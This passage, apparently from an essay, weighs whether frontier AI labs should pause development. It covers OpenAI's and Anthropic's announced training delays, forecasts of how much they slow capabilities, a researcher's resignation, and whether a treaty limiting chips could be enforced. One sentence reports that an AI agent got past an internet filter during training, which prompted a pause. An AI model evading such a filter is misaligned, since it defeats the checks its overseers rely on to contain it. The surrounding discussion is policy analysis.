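|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training of GPT-6 Astra | A little over two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not given in its November statement |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January or later |
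| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days after training |

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* describes OpenAI's summer pause before it released Astra to a limited set of users. The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' statements of 30 November, says OpenAI believed that pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. OpenAI also proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved.

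Anthropic announced its own delay the same day to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). According to Yicai, the company is moving more than 100 additional people to safety work, has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and will wait longer if it misses its safety targets in January.

The length of the delay depends on what work continues during the pause. Lifland's group estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would carry on. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic applied the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about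 four. Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) was scornful in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In September he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After the November essay, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is six generations of models away, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to less than three months.

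Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the safety work is finished. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filings for its stock-market listing. False statements there carry legal risk, so the writer believes Anthropic did postpone something.

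These pauses don't show whether the build side's main claim is right, that if one company stops, the others carry on. Anthropic kept releasing models after OpenAI's pauses, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more on 9 November, which seems to support the claim. But Anthropic then delayed its next model, so OpenAI's restraint may have made it easier for Anthropic to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's own security incidents could explain both companies' decisions equally well.

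If the leading company closed, the direct effect would be small, because the next company would reach the same point roughly when the lead ran out, several months later. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. The indirect effect could go either way, because the remaining companies would have one fewer rival to chase but could hire its staff. Finding out which matters more would require a leading company to stop for a year or so while outsiders measured what its competitors did. If they slowed down too, that would count against Amodei's second step. If they caught up and passed it without changing their plans, people who tell individual companies to quit would have to explain what that achieves.

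That result would not undermine MIRI's argument, because MIRI asks governments to stop everyone. The same evidence is a much bigger problem for the claim that a single engineer should resign to slow AI down.

### Whether insiders change companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026). A friend had tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but he had continued. In a profile carried by Hindustan Times, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he had assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

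According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much pressure, but he didn't call it fake. He said researchers who see the danger continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone, and that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

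Some supporters of faster development called Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They spread his message quickly, but a campaigning network would do that with any useful resignation. Money is a poor explanation for his decision, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

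Coxon's career offers evidence for both sides. Anthropic's reputation attracted a talented researcher, as Amodei's Race to the Top predicts, but to work that makes models more capable. He left because he didn't find he could change enough there to justify staying. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British mathematics team as a teenager, had left Anthropic's safety staff for METR two weeks earlier. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and kept his job.

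Hubinger was able to say so, which is evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published his September essay within days. In it he proposed three steps: outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. Anthropic immediately committed to the first.

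OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on the day the essay appeared. This is probably the best example so far of one company's safety promise spreading to another. But OpenAI also had its own reasons after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman said its leaders had already been discussing a slower pace for weeks. Keeping the promise has been harder, and Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

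Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, doesn't think companies should decide how fast AI advances. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he grants that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A leader loses less than its rivals if everyone agrees to keep their current positions. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Amodei answers part of the objection in his November essay by asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. He also says self-regulation by large technology companies shouldn't be treated as a complete solution.

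The build side would have a better case if companies kept an expensive safety practice for years, outsiders could check it, and rivals copied it without a scandal pushing them to. The dropped pause pledge weakens that case. The stop side tends to treat every concession as public relations, but it should reconsider if insiders got a company to give up a profitable model when no regulator or journalist was watching. Outsiders would need the evaluators' reports to learn of this, so it matters how much access the evaluators get.

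### Whether anyone could enforce a treaty

If companies can't stop alone, governments would have to act together to stop them. One of Tegmark's readers complained that Yudkowsky asks for an agreement far broader than any existing one, while Russia is at war in Europe and China threatens Taiwan, and leaves others to work out how to get it. He would have preferred something closer to the limited US deals with Russia over warheads and with Iran over uranium. MIRI has since published a draft agreement, so the charge that it ignores the details is now weaker.

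The OpenAI employee who wouldn't sign Tegmark's statement expected a ban to make research more dangerous by driving it into secrecy. Another reader replied that the statement didn't have to mean a treaty. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to hold off on some recombinant DNA experiments without any law requiring it, though they weren't competing for a market worth trillions of dollars.

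Supporters of a treaty usually start with chips, as Soares does, but a limit on chips alone would slow progress without stopping it. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as useful. Suppose a treaty freezes the first and leaves the second alone. Progress that would have taken five years would then take

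5 × ln(4.5 × 3) / ln(3) ≈ 11.8 years,

a gain of nearly seven. But if AI speeds up research until algorithms improve tenfold each year, the same five years of progress takes only 8.3, and the gain falls to a little over three. This is one reason why Soares wants to ban the research too, although inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people with a clever idea than a building full of chips.

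The American and Chinese governments have shown little interest in stopping. President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Beijing dismissed it as coming from a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Yet that same month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei can cite the refusals when he calls a pause infeasible. Yudkowsky's side can answer that most treaties look impossible until governments are frightened enough, and that the two countries had no such channel a year earlier.

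Amodei's plan has its own difficulty with China, because he wants to coordinate with Beijing while keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The chip controls protect the American lead, which gives American companies time to slow down, but they also make it easier for Chinese officials to say that talk of safety is a way to hold their country back. Lifland doubts that the lead is anywhere near long enough for the safety work he thinks necessary, so he considers a deal with China close to essential.

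A trial could settle part of this dispute. The two governments could let inspectors count the chips in a few large data centres, then try to hide a training run from them. If the inspectors kept missing it, the stop side would have to admit that its treaty couldn't yet work, but if they kept finding it, "infeasible" would no longer be a good reason to go on building. Amodei could still argue that AI will do great good and can be made safe. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, a question Scott Alexander had already asked. If Amodei said yes, his disagreement with MIRI would be mostly about what governments can be persuaded to do, whereas if he said no, it would be about whether the world should stop even when it can.
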